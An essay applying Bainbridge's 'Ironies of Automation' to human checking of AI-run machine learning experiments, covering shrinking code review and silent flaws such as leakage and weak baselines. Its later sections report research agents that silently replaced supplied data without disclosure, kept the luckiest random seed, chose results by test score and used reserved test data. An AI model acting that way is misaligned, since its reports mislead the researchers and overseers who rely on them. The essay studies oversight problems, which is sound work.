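# Ironies of automation in human checking of AI-run machine learning experiments

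## Bainbridge's argument and what checking an AI-run experiment involves

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a task from data, and research in the field relies largely on experiments. A researcher changes how a model learns, trains it, and measures whether it improved. AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code over many steps, can now do all of this. In an AI-run experiment, the agent writes the code, runs it and reports the result, while a person sets the goal or approves the output. A person, here called the reviewer, must still decide whether to rely on the agent's code, result or paper.

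Most reviewers learned to judge research code by writing it, but some no longer write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a researcher named Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." This raises the question of whether people who no longer write research code can still tell when it is wrong.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, took up the same question for aircraft cockpits and for process plants such as power stations and chemical works. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, writes that operator errors had contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and that managers, designers and regulators were by then calling for systems without human operators. He found that about 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's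 five-page paper by late 2016.

### What Bainbridge argued

Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, read her more narrowly, taking an irony to be a solution that makes the problem bigger. Bainbridge's main example is that the more advanced a control system becomes, the more may depend on its human operator.

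Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable will try to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, and she held that these can be a major source of operating problems, though she conceded that hardly anyone publishes figures on this. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that may come with little support.

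The operator monitors the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, takes over or calls someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves the plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the plant's response, because a strange reading could come from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

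Taking over also requires diagnosis. People can efficiently recall how a process behaves only if they use that knowledge often, and they acquire it only by acting on the process and seeing what follows. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Diagnosis also depends on a picture of what the process is currently doing, which operators build up from their own recent predictions and decisions. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire this picture, which someone who has to step in suddenly does not have.

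Bainbridge argued that monitoring also requires skill, so an unskilled person cannot simply watch the dials and call for help. Attention lapses when little happens, but a monitor must also know what correct behaviour looks like at each point in the process, which is the same knowledge that fades. The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. When a computer weighs more factors at greater speed than the operator can, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task", since it is hard to see what qualifies human judgement to approve decisions it was too weak to make.

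Bainbridge's 1983 paper synthesizes other people's studies, and their findings are mixed. One study she cites found that pilots had better control without an autopilot when they managed a single variable, but better control with one in a complex cockpit simulator. Automation can improve overall performance and still make the human's remaining work harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and makes a stronger claim, that the operator's skill and awareness degrade more as the system becomes more capable. Nothing in the 1983 paper tests whether degradation increases with capability.

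### One experiment from goal to paper

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, built The AI Scientist-v2, a system that turns an idea into a finished paper. They submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. That paper studied compositional generalisation, a network's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system added a penalty on large differences between the network's internal representations of successive steps, and found no significant benefit.

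People supplied little more than the workshop's theme. As Yamada, Lange and colleagues explain in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the system proposed hypotheses, discarded those too close to published work and drafted plans, and the team picked the most promising outputs at each stage. At this point a reviewer is checking a written plan. Plans from coding agents often run past 50 or 100 lines, all in the same confident tone, and Friedrichsen observes in *AI and the ironies of automation* that the occasional wrong step tends to be deep inside the plan.

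The next thing to check is the data split. The model adjusts its internal numbers to fit the training data. Researchers use validation data, which stays out of training, to choose among settings or versions of the model. They use held-out data, often called the test set, only for the final measurement, never for training or design choices. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) built synthetic tasks for *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, an examination of systems like Sakana's. A typical dataset in these tasks had 2,000 training, 500 validation and 1,000 test examples. Leakage occurs when the model or the researcher's choices are influenced by information that would not be available in real use, making the measured score too high. The simplest case is when the same example appears in both the training and test data.

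A reviewer sees the split between training and test data only as a few lines of a script. The AI Scientist-v2 loads public datasets with ready-made splits where it can, using one standard command. The compositional experiment used synthetic arithmetic expressions, and the team's own assessment of the paper listed possible dataset overlap among its problems. The team had chosen its three submissions partly by checking that the code implemented the idea correctly, but overlap is a property of the data, and a person can miss it even when reading the loading command carefully.

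When an agent edits existing code, the reviewer usually gets a diff, a list of the lines removed and added. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) reproduces several from autoresearch, a framework by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which the agent may change only one file, the training script. In the fourteenth iteration of one run, the agent changed a setting of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the model, from 0.95 to 0.97. In the twenty-seventh, it swapped one kind of normalisation layer for another. Anyone can see these changes in the diff, but judging whether 0.97 is sensible, or whether it interacts with code forty lines further down, takes someone who has trained models.

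Training produces logs, and curves that plot the model's error as it learns. The AI Scientist-v2 checks its own runs and marks one "buggy" if the code crashes, or if a second model that inspects the figures finds a fault such as a missing legend or a misleading plot. A run that finishes and yields clean figures counts as non-buggy, regardless of what it computed. The agent is often also the first to read the curves. In Hugging Face's *Autoresearch for data*, an agent compares each finished run with earlier ones on ten benchmarks and picks the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that best represents the run. It then writes its conclusions in a logbook for people and later agents, so a person who reads only the logbook sees the agent's interpretation of the results.

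Scores also vary by chance. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It typically determines the model's initial state and the order of the training examples, so the same code gives a slightly different result with another seed. The AI Scientist-v2 repeats its selected experiments with several seeds and reports the mean and spread. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe an agent at Anthropic that tried many seeds, kept the model from the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

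The reviewer usually receives the evaluation as a table comparing the new method with a baseline, the existing method it has to beat. The baseline's number depends on who measures it. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model to a fixed error in as few steps as possible. The public leaderboard had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but under the company's own verification rule it passed at 3,290. If an agent's method passed at 3,250 under the company's rule, it would have saved 40 steps compared with the company's baseline figure but none compared with the leaderboard's.

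The figure in the table may also be unreliable because the same validation examples were used many times. Autoresearch agents edit the script, train for about five minutes, read the validation score, keep the change if the score improved, and start again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's success to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous". That is true of each comparison, but over hundreds of them the agent selects changes that suit those particular validation examples, a risk that *MAGNET* (2026) calls adaptive overfitting. *MAGNET* uses a separate held-out set for the final report to address this. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions for scoring without limit, and concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set". They then tried two of the resulting ideas on entirely different datasets.

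The paper is the last thing to check, and it is all that most outside reviewers receive. The workshop's reviewers complained that the Sakana paper did not sufficiently justify its choice of penalty. The team, which also had the code and data, identified further problems: the possible overlap, inaccurate figure captions and an unclear account of which part of the network the penalty applied to. Luo and colleagues tested how much logs and code help an automated auditor, itself a language model, detect four kinds of methodological flaw. The auditor classified 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. These figures do not measure how well human reviewers would do, but they suggest that little evidence of such flaws reaches the paper.

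### Monitoring, diagnosis and takeover in research

Bainbridge's tasks recur at each of these stages, and almost everything in the takeover column below is work that researchers used to do themselves.

| Stage | Monitoring: noticing that... | Diagnosis: finding out why | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and plan | the experiment could not answer the question | Identify the faulty assumption | Redesign the experiment |
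| Data split | the score is too good for the task | Trace the examples and compare the sets | Rebuild the split |
| Code | the change does not match the plan | Read the surrounding code, run small cases | Write the correct version |
| Training | a curve has the wrong shape | Separate a bug from a bad setting or an unlucky seed | Fix and retrain |
| Evaluation | the gain is within chance variation, or the baseline is weak | Add seeds, retune the baseline | Measure again on fresh held-out data |
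| Write-up | the text claims more than the runs support | Match each claim to logs and code | Redo the analysis or drop the claim |

A case from biology shows how much the work in the monitoring column depends on knowledge of the field. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a laboratory testing agents on ordinary analysis tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct procedure averages the speeds for each fly and then across flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. They found the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps, and they recognised it because they knew how their field computes such averages.

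Research reviewers also lack the knowledge of the current state that Bainbridge's manual operators came in early to get. Someone who writes an experiment picks up dozens of small facts, such as which setting was fragile or which file looked odd. A reviewer who starts from the diff or the paper has to reconstruct them. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that people who approve an agent's actions one at a time need expert judgement and a grasp of everything the agent has done so far for each approval.

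Reviewers can tell the agent to make the repair, an option plant operators lacked. This saves the manual work but makes the reviewer a monitor again, with new code to judge.

### Where the plant analogy is weak

In a control room, an alarm sounds when a temperature or pressure crosses a limit that engineers set in advance. Most experiments have no comparable alarm for a wrong result. The nearest equivalent is a crash, and agents commonly deal with crashes themselves. The agent in *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on the later stages of training, set a watch on its own training log that would wake the agent when a chosen event occurred, but did not alert a person.

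Errors that do not crash the code can go unnoticed. The fly laboratory also worried about agents that move data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If the agent forgets the difference, every label is one video frame away from the movement it describes, but the code still runs and the plot looks plausible. Bainbridge described a similar problem in which automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is too large to contain, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent that keeps debugging until its script runs may likewise remove the symptoms and leave the fault, and this problem is worse for research reviewers than for plant operators.

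Reviewers of AI-run experiments have more time than plant operators. Some plant failures develop within seconds, too fast for a person to respond, whereas a suspicious result can wait for days. This is encouraging for research, because Bainbridge ended her paper by noting that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Friedrichsen doubts that reviewers will get the time. He argues that companies adopt agents for speed, and that a reviewer who has to keep up must understand the output far faster than anyone could have produced it. He offers no data for this observation about corporate habits, but it is consistent with how fast agents can work. At five minutes a run, a single autoresearch agent can get through nearly 300 experiments in a day. Still, this pressure comes from a management decision, which managers can reverse, while the speed of a reactor failure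 is set by physics.

Most experiments are also easy to stop and repeat, which puts them among Bainbridge's easier cases. She advised automatic shut-down for processes that are simple and inexpensive to shut down. Her hard cases were those that someone has to keep going, such as an aircraft in flight. In the study by Wen and colleagues, each training run took less than two hours, and an hour of an agent's work cost about $22. The advantage shrinks as runs get larger, and repeating a run exposes only some kinds of error. Running the same script with new seeds exposes a lucky result but not leakage, because the second run reads the same contaminated files and returns much the same inflated score. To catch leakage, somebody has to rewrite the split or the evaluation from scratch, or be able to recognise a correct one when another agent writes it.

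## How much AI-written research work people still read

Agents now write most of the code at the largest AI laboratories. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% covers only production code and leaves out some of Claude's lines because the company cannot always trace them. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites similar statements from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who put the share there at 80%, and from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said that AI generates 75% of new code and engineers approve it.

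In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote much of it, while the engineer directed and reviewed. Lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 once Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer.

Lines of code overstate useful work, and Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, which the company also thinks is somewhat high. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, gives a lower estimate based on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.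 Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Progress in models also depends on computing power and good ideas, so it could lag behind coding even if every extra line were useful.

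A reviewer, however, has to read a useless line as carefully as a useful one. Some of the extra code also does work that people would never have attempted. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic's explanation is that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind, and anyone who reviews the fixes has the same problem.

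### From writing to approving

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the share of the company's research and development done by AI. Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August. The term comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI and means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work.

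Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but does none of it fully on its own. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. The 26% figure is therefore itself AI-produced, and it depends on how Anthropic divided the work into tasks.

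OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' working time instead. It reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing capacity had grown too.

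At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks over the preceding six months that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But people can intervene because a run failed or a number looked odd, without reading any code. Anthropic's staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. The lower rate alone doesn't show whether Claude makes fewer mistakes, people look less closely, or both.

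Some staff say they have stopped writing or reading code. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any for about five months. Another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and realising that they no longer knew what they had been doing. This is close to the situation of Bainbridge's operator, who must take over suddenly without a current picture of the process. Selsam, who works at OpenAI and barely looks at raw code, wrote that researchers are becoming less able, and less willing, to take "true ownership" of research that models drive. A colleague who posts as "roon" said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's model to read another's output. People were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, he said. Anthropic picked its quotations from internal discussions, and Selsam was writing a statement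 about AI risk, so these accounts don't show how common the experience is.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Elsewhere in the paper, it says that human code review has already become a new bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, conclude that human attention in general has become a bottleneck. They found that employees respond by building tools to keep track of their agents, that the company hires a smaller share of junior technical staff, and that hiring managers increasingly value judgement over technical expertise. If people acquire that judgement by writing code, as Bainbridge's argument implies, fewer of them will have the chance to develop it.

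### What has happened to code review

The laboratories publish no comparable figures on review, but open-source projects leave a public record. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer proposes changes as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on or approve before someone merges it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compares the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 across 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. The team looked at merged pull requests that at least one person other than the author had reviewed, and calculated how many comments human reviewers had attached to particular lines for each line added or deleted. They counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request so that a few long arguments would not dominate.

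In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.82 for pull requests with no sign of AI use and 1.44 for those with signs of it. People still reviewed about the same share of pull requests without signs of AI use, about 78% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. The share was 71% for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when projects with more contributors are given more weight.

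Much of the fall in comments per line comes from larger pull requests. Based on the study's totals, reviewed pull requests without signs of AI use averaged about 370 changed lines in early 2024 and 600 in June 2026. Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1, while comments per line fell by more than half. Reviewers seem to give each pull request a little less attention and to spread it over many more lines.

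Fewer comments need not mean worse review. Automated tools may remove small faults before a person looks, the code may be cleaner, and a reviewer may read every line and find nothing to say. The line count also includes program-generated files, which nobody needs to read closely. However, *Comprehension Audits* cites a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release. The comparison between AI and non-AI code is weaker evidence than the overall trend, because the team could detect AI use only from traces such as automatic signatures. By the end, they found traces in 17% of pull requests, and the rest must include plenty of AI-written code.

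The study's most dramatic figure is its least reliable. For 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, the share that a person reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. But among projects that were active throughout, the share was still 44%, so most of the drop comes from a change in which projects the data cover.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at a single organisation, a mid-sized business software company with several hundred engineers and no limit on their AI use. In June 2025 its technology chief told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. By April 2026 the number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month, and agents had written about 90% of them.

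| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
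| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of unreviewed pull requests grew faster than the percentages suggest, because the total grew too. If 11% of pull requests went without human review before the mandate, and 32% of a total three times as large did afterwards, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the mandate, but approved roughly twice as many without comment afterwards.

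Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written changes than with others. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than the others. The strain on reviewers came from the total volume of changes.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects. The result is less reassuring for research than for business software, because somebody has to notice a fault before they can undo it. Customers complain when a product breaks, but an experiment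 with an inflated score has no customers, and the people who use its result may welcome the high score rather than question it.

### How much one person could read

A person who reads 250 words a minute can read 600,000 words in a 40-hour week. This calculation assumes a reading speed that suits ordinary prose, and it leaves no time for meetings, thinking or running experiments.

Finished code fits within this limit in many projects. In the open-source study, the median regular contributor submitted about 17,700 changed lines in the second quarter of 2026, up from 6,300 in early 2024. That is about 1,400 lines a week, which would take less than an hour to read as prose at ten words a line. Checking code is slower, and at an assumed 300 lines an hour it would take four and a half hours a week, compared with about an hour and a half in 2024. A colleague can still manage that for one contributor,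 or even several. Anthropic's increase is harder to keep up with. If a colleague needed an hour to review what a typical engineer merged in a day in 2024, reviewing a day's code at the same pace would now take eight hours, a full working day.

Agents also produce plans, logs, failed attempts and explanations, and a person can read only a fraction of these. At OpenAI, agents work 3.1 hours for each human hour, so a person who did nothing but read could keep up only if each agent averaged at most about 80 words a minute. Wilmers and colleagues put Anthropic's ratio at six to one by August 2026, which lowers the limit to about 40 words a minute, roughly the speed of an average typist. Agents write much faster than that, though they spend part of their time waiting for code to run. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week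 to read everything their agents produce, which is 300,000 words each at the assumed reading speed.

Short experiments make the problem worse. At nearly 300 runs a day, one autoresearch agent completes about 2,000 experiments a week. A full-time reviewer would have about 70 seconds for each, enough time to read 300 words. That is plenty for a diff that changes one setting, but not for the log, the training curve and the surrounding code.

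Someone who reviews only the finished code can miss faults in how the agent produced it. The agent described by Wen and colleagues tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and its final script may not have shown how many others it had tried. To find out, a reviewer would have to look through the discarded runs, the part of the record that people have least time to read.

Laboratories already use software to choose what people see. At Anthropic, automated monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and human reviewers see about 50 of the highest-priority ones, according to IT之家. This monitoring is meant to oversee what agents do on the company's systems, so it would not obviously give high priority to a research error such as accidentally letting test examples into the training data.

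## Flaws that make an ML experiment wrong while it looks right

A silent flaw is an error that causes no crash, failed test or odd-looking number. Several are common in machine learning, such as letting test examples into the training data. Most of them raise the reported score, so a reviewer has to be suspicious of the result everyone hoped for. The traces they leave are usually in the code, the data or the discarded runs, and seldom in the results table.

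### Leakage

Leakage can occur even if no test example appears in the training set. A well-known textbook demonstration uses 50 samples, split evenly between two classes. Each sample has 5,000 measurements, which are random numbers unrelated to its class. No classifier can do better than guessing, so the true error rate is 50%.

The analyst picks the 100 measurements that correlate best with the class labels across all 50 samples, then uses them to build a classifier that gives each new sample the label of the most similar known one. The analyst estimates the classifier's error with cross-validation, which splits the samples into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. Over 50 simulations, the estimated error averaged 3%.

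The mistake is choosing the measurements before splitting the data for cross-validation. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random measurement and the labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the best 100 of 5,000 will reach roughly 0.3 or more by luck. These chance correlations hold across all 50 samples, including the ones that cross-validation later leaves out. In a random ten of the samples, the chosen measurements still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels. If the analyst instead chooses new measurements in each round using only the training part, their correlation with the labels in the left-out part averages about zero, and the classifier does no better than chance.

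In code, the right and wrong versions may differ only in whether one line comes before a loop or inside it. Both versions run, and the line looks fine on its own. To suspect it, a reviewer has to know that any step that uses the labels is part of training. Even this rule may be too lenient. The textbook permits screening that ignores the labels, such as keeping the 1,000 measurements that vary most, before the split. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) argues that this can bias the estimate too, although leading statisticians believe it is safe.

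*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a related mistake by an agent in a project to identify songs at live concerts. Meiklejohn had told the agent to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. The agent was training a model to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song, and it divided pairs of recordings at random between training and test. The same recording could appear in both sets with different partners, so the model could score well by recognising performances from the training data. When Meiklejohn corrected the split, the score fell, though some real signal remained. A search for duplicate rows would have missed the problem because no pair appeared in both sets. To catch it, a reviewer had to know that the data should be split by performance rather than by pair.

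Leakage can also happen before the experiment starts. Language models train on web text, which may include a public benchmark's questions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which accuracy dropped by up to 8% when researchers re-created a benchmark with new questions. The agent's script would not reveal this leakage. Tests can check whether a model has memorised a benchmark, but the survey describes them as noisy and contested.

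The usual sign of such a flaw is a score that is too good. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) treats test performance that matches or exceeds training performance as a strong warning sign, though not as proof. An error rate of 3% would alarm anyone who knew that the data were random. In real research nobody knows the true error rate, so the reviewer has to judge what scores are plausible for the task, and a small leak may raise the score by only a point or two, which is easy to believe.

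People make these errors too. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews of published research that uses machine learning in many fields. One review found leakage in all 62 radiology papers it covered. Others found it in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 11 of 58 in software engineering. Researchers tend to write such reviews where they already suspect a problem, so these rates probably overstate how common leakage is in general. Still, agents learn to write analysis code partly from human-written research like this.

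### Weak and mismatched baselines

A method's gain is measured against a baseline, so a poor baseline can produce a gain as easily as a good method can. Typically, a researcher tunes the new method over dozens of runs, then runs the baseline once with its default settings. The comparison then reflects tuning effort as well as the method's merit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises tuning the baseline with at least as much care and computation as the new method, and stating the budget, such as 30 validation runs for each. It cites 2021 work by Andrychowicz and colleagues as evidence that many apparent improvements shrink or disappear with proper tuning.

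Agents can easily end up tuning their own method much more than the baseline. An agent that spends a night improving one script has tuned its method hundreds of times, and nothing in that loop prompts it to improve the baseline too. The logs would show many runs of the method and a single run of the baseline. To notice the problem, a reviewer who sees only the final table needs to know roughly what score other people get with the baseline.

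*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an extreme case from a study in which AI agents tried to take four research ideas from proposal to paper. One idea was to improve Dreamer, a published method that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. The agent rebuilt Dreamer as the baseline but passed it zeros in place of the real rewards, so the part of the network that estimates future reward had nothing to learn from, while other parts went on training. The baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks, but the agents still went ahead with the comparison, which an evaluation agent later judged invalid. Anyone who looks up the published figure will notice a 95% gap, but a bug that lowers the baseline's score by 5% could pass for ordinary variation between laboratories.

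The baseline may also not suit the question. In the same project, the agents chose a task with continuous controls but a baseline built for discrete inputs. Or the two numbers being compared may come from different measurements, as with the leaderboard figure that differed from Prime Intellect's own by 40 steps.

### Lucky seeds and selection on test results

Suppose that a method's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, following a normal distribution. An agent trains a new method with ten seeds and reports the best run, while the baseline gets one run. Suppose also that the new method is worthless, so both have the same true average. The expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution is

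n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ(x) is the density at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. For ten draws this is about 1.54. The best run should therefore land 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 points above the average, while the baseline's single run is, on average, average. The worthless method appears to gain 0.77 points.

| Runs to choose from | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | False gain in points |
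|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The false gain also appears reliably. All eleven runs are equally likely to score highest, so the best of the ten beats the single baseline run ten times out of eleven. Most of the false gain comes from the first few seeds. Ten seeds produce a gain of 0.77 points, and another ninety add less than half a point.

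Real seeds behave much like this. In 2021 Picard, a computer vision researcher, scanned up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The variance was not very large, but it was "surprisingly easy" to find a seed that did much better or much worse than average. Agents also find such seeds. In a Hacker News thread posted by simonpure, a reader noticed that the last improvement in Karpathy's published plot of an autoresearch run was "random seed 42 -> 137". Karpathy commented that "These things are fragile", and adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session, including the new seed, did not replicate in the next.

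To judge a small gain, a reviewer needs to know how much the score varies when only the random seed changes, and many tables omit this figure. Thomas (2026, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*) had found several changes that improved a small language model, one of which lowered its error measure from 3.692 to 3.678, less than half a percent. Thomas then trained seven more models to find out whether such differences were noise. In a large project, that check could take more compute than the original experiment.

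The option that looks best in a noisy comparison is probably not as good as it looks, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the idea to systems in which a language model proposes changes to itself and keeps the ones that score higher. It cites Arce's audit of 41 papers on self-improving agents, which found that most of the papers fell into at least two evaluation traps.

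The same arithmetic applies when an agent tries ten versions of a method and picks one by its test score. Luo and colleagues checked for this in The AI Scientist-v2 and in Agent Laboratory, another system that runs the process from literature review to written report. They gave each system sets of five finished experiments, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores, and had it choose which one to report. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged, so a system that ignored test scores would have chosen as before.

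Both systems changed their choices. Over 200 trials, Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist-v2, the figure fell from 82% to 31.5%. After the reversal, it picked the experiment with the worst validation score and the best test score in 49% of trials, up from zero. Both designs pass test results to the component that chooses the winner, so this can happen without intent to cheat, but the reported score no longer measures performance on unseen data.

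A flaw in a written plan may be only a few words long. *Tampered ML* (2026) plants realistic flaws in the designs of published experiments, and one altered design tunes the method's settings directly on the test set. Often the plan is correct but the agent doesn't follow it. In a second attempt at the song project, Meiklejohn reserved 25 recordings for a final test. A data file labeled them as reserved, but nothing prevented the program from opening them, and it used 22 of them while still choosing its method. A reviewer could discover this only by tracing which files each analysis had read.

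Selection can also happen in the choice of what to write about. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents two open problems on which human teams were preparing papers, then asked members of those teams to review the results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says the agent was built on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to work. Both reviewers rejected the papers, and one of them, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Africa had spent months on the same question, unlike most people who will review an agent's paper.

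### Substituted data and metrics that miss the question

Luo and colleagues designed their test for leakage so that they knew the highest score a valid experiment could be expected to reach. They invented a puzzle so that no model could have seen it in training. In the puzzle, a hidden rule accepts or rejects a sequence of coloured shapes. They then randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test data. In half of the runs, they did the same to the training data. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would mean that something was wrong with the experiment.

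In 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% three times and 97.48% once. The team investigated and found that the system had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with synthetic data it had generated, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. They did not find the leakage they had been testing for. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither case. The reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping.

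A score of 100% is easy to question when the ceiling is 70%, but Luo and colleagues knew the ceiling only because they had built the task. Even they would have found Agent Laboratory's two cases harder to notice. The run on a subset scored 71%, one point over the ceiling, and the run on synthetic data scored 66%, four points under it. The evidence was in the code, for example in a line that loads part of a file, and only someone who knows how many examples the full dataset has would notice the problem there.

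An agent may also test its method on real datasets that happen to make the method look good. Luo and colleagues gave agents a list of 20 datasets of graded difficulty and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels, but when the researchers showed it the best existing score on each dataset, the share of easy datasets it chose rose from 18% to 47%. Each of these choices looks reasonable in a paper that names only the four datasets used.

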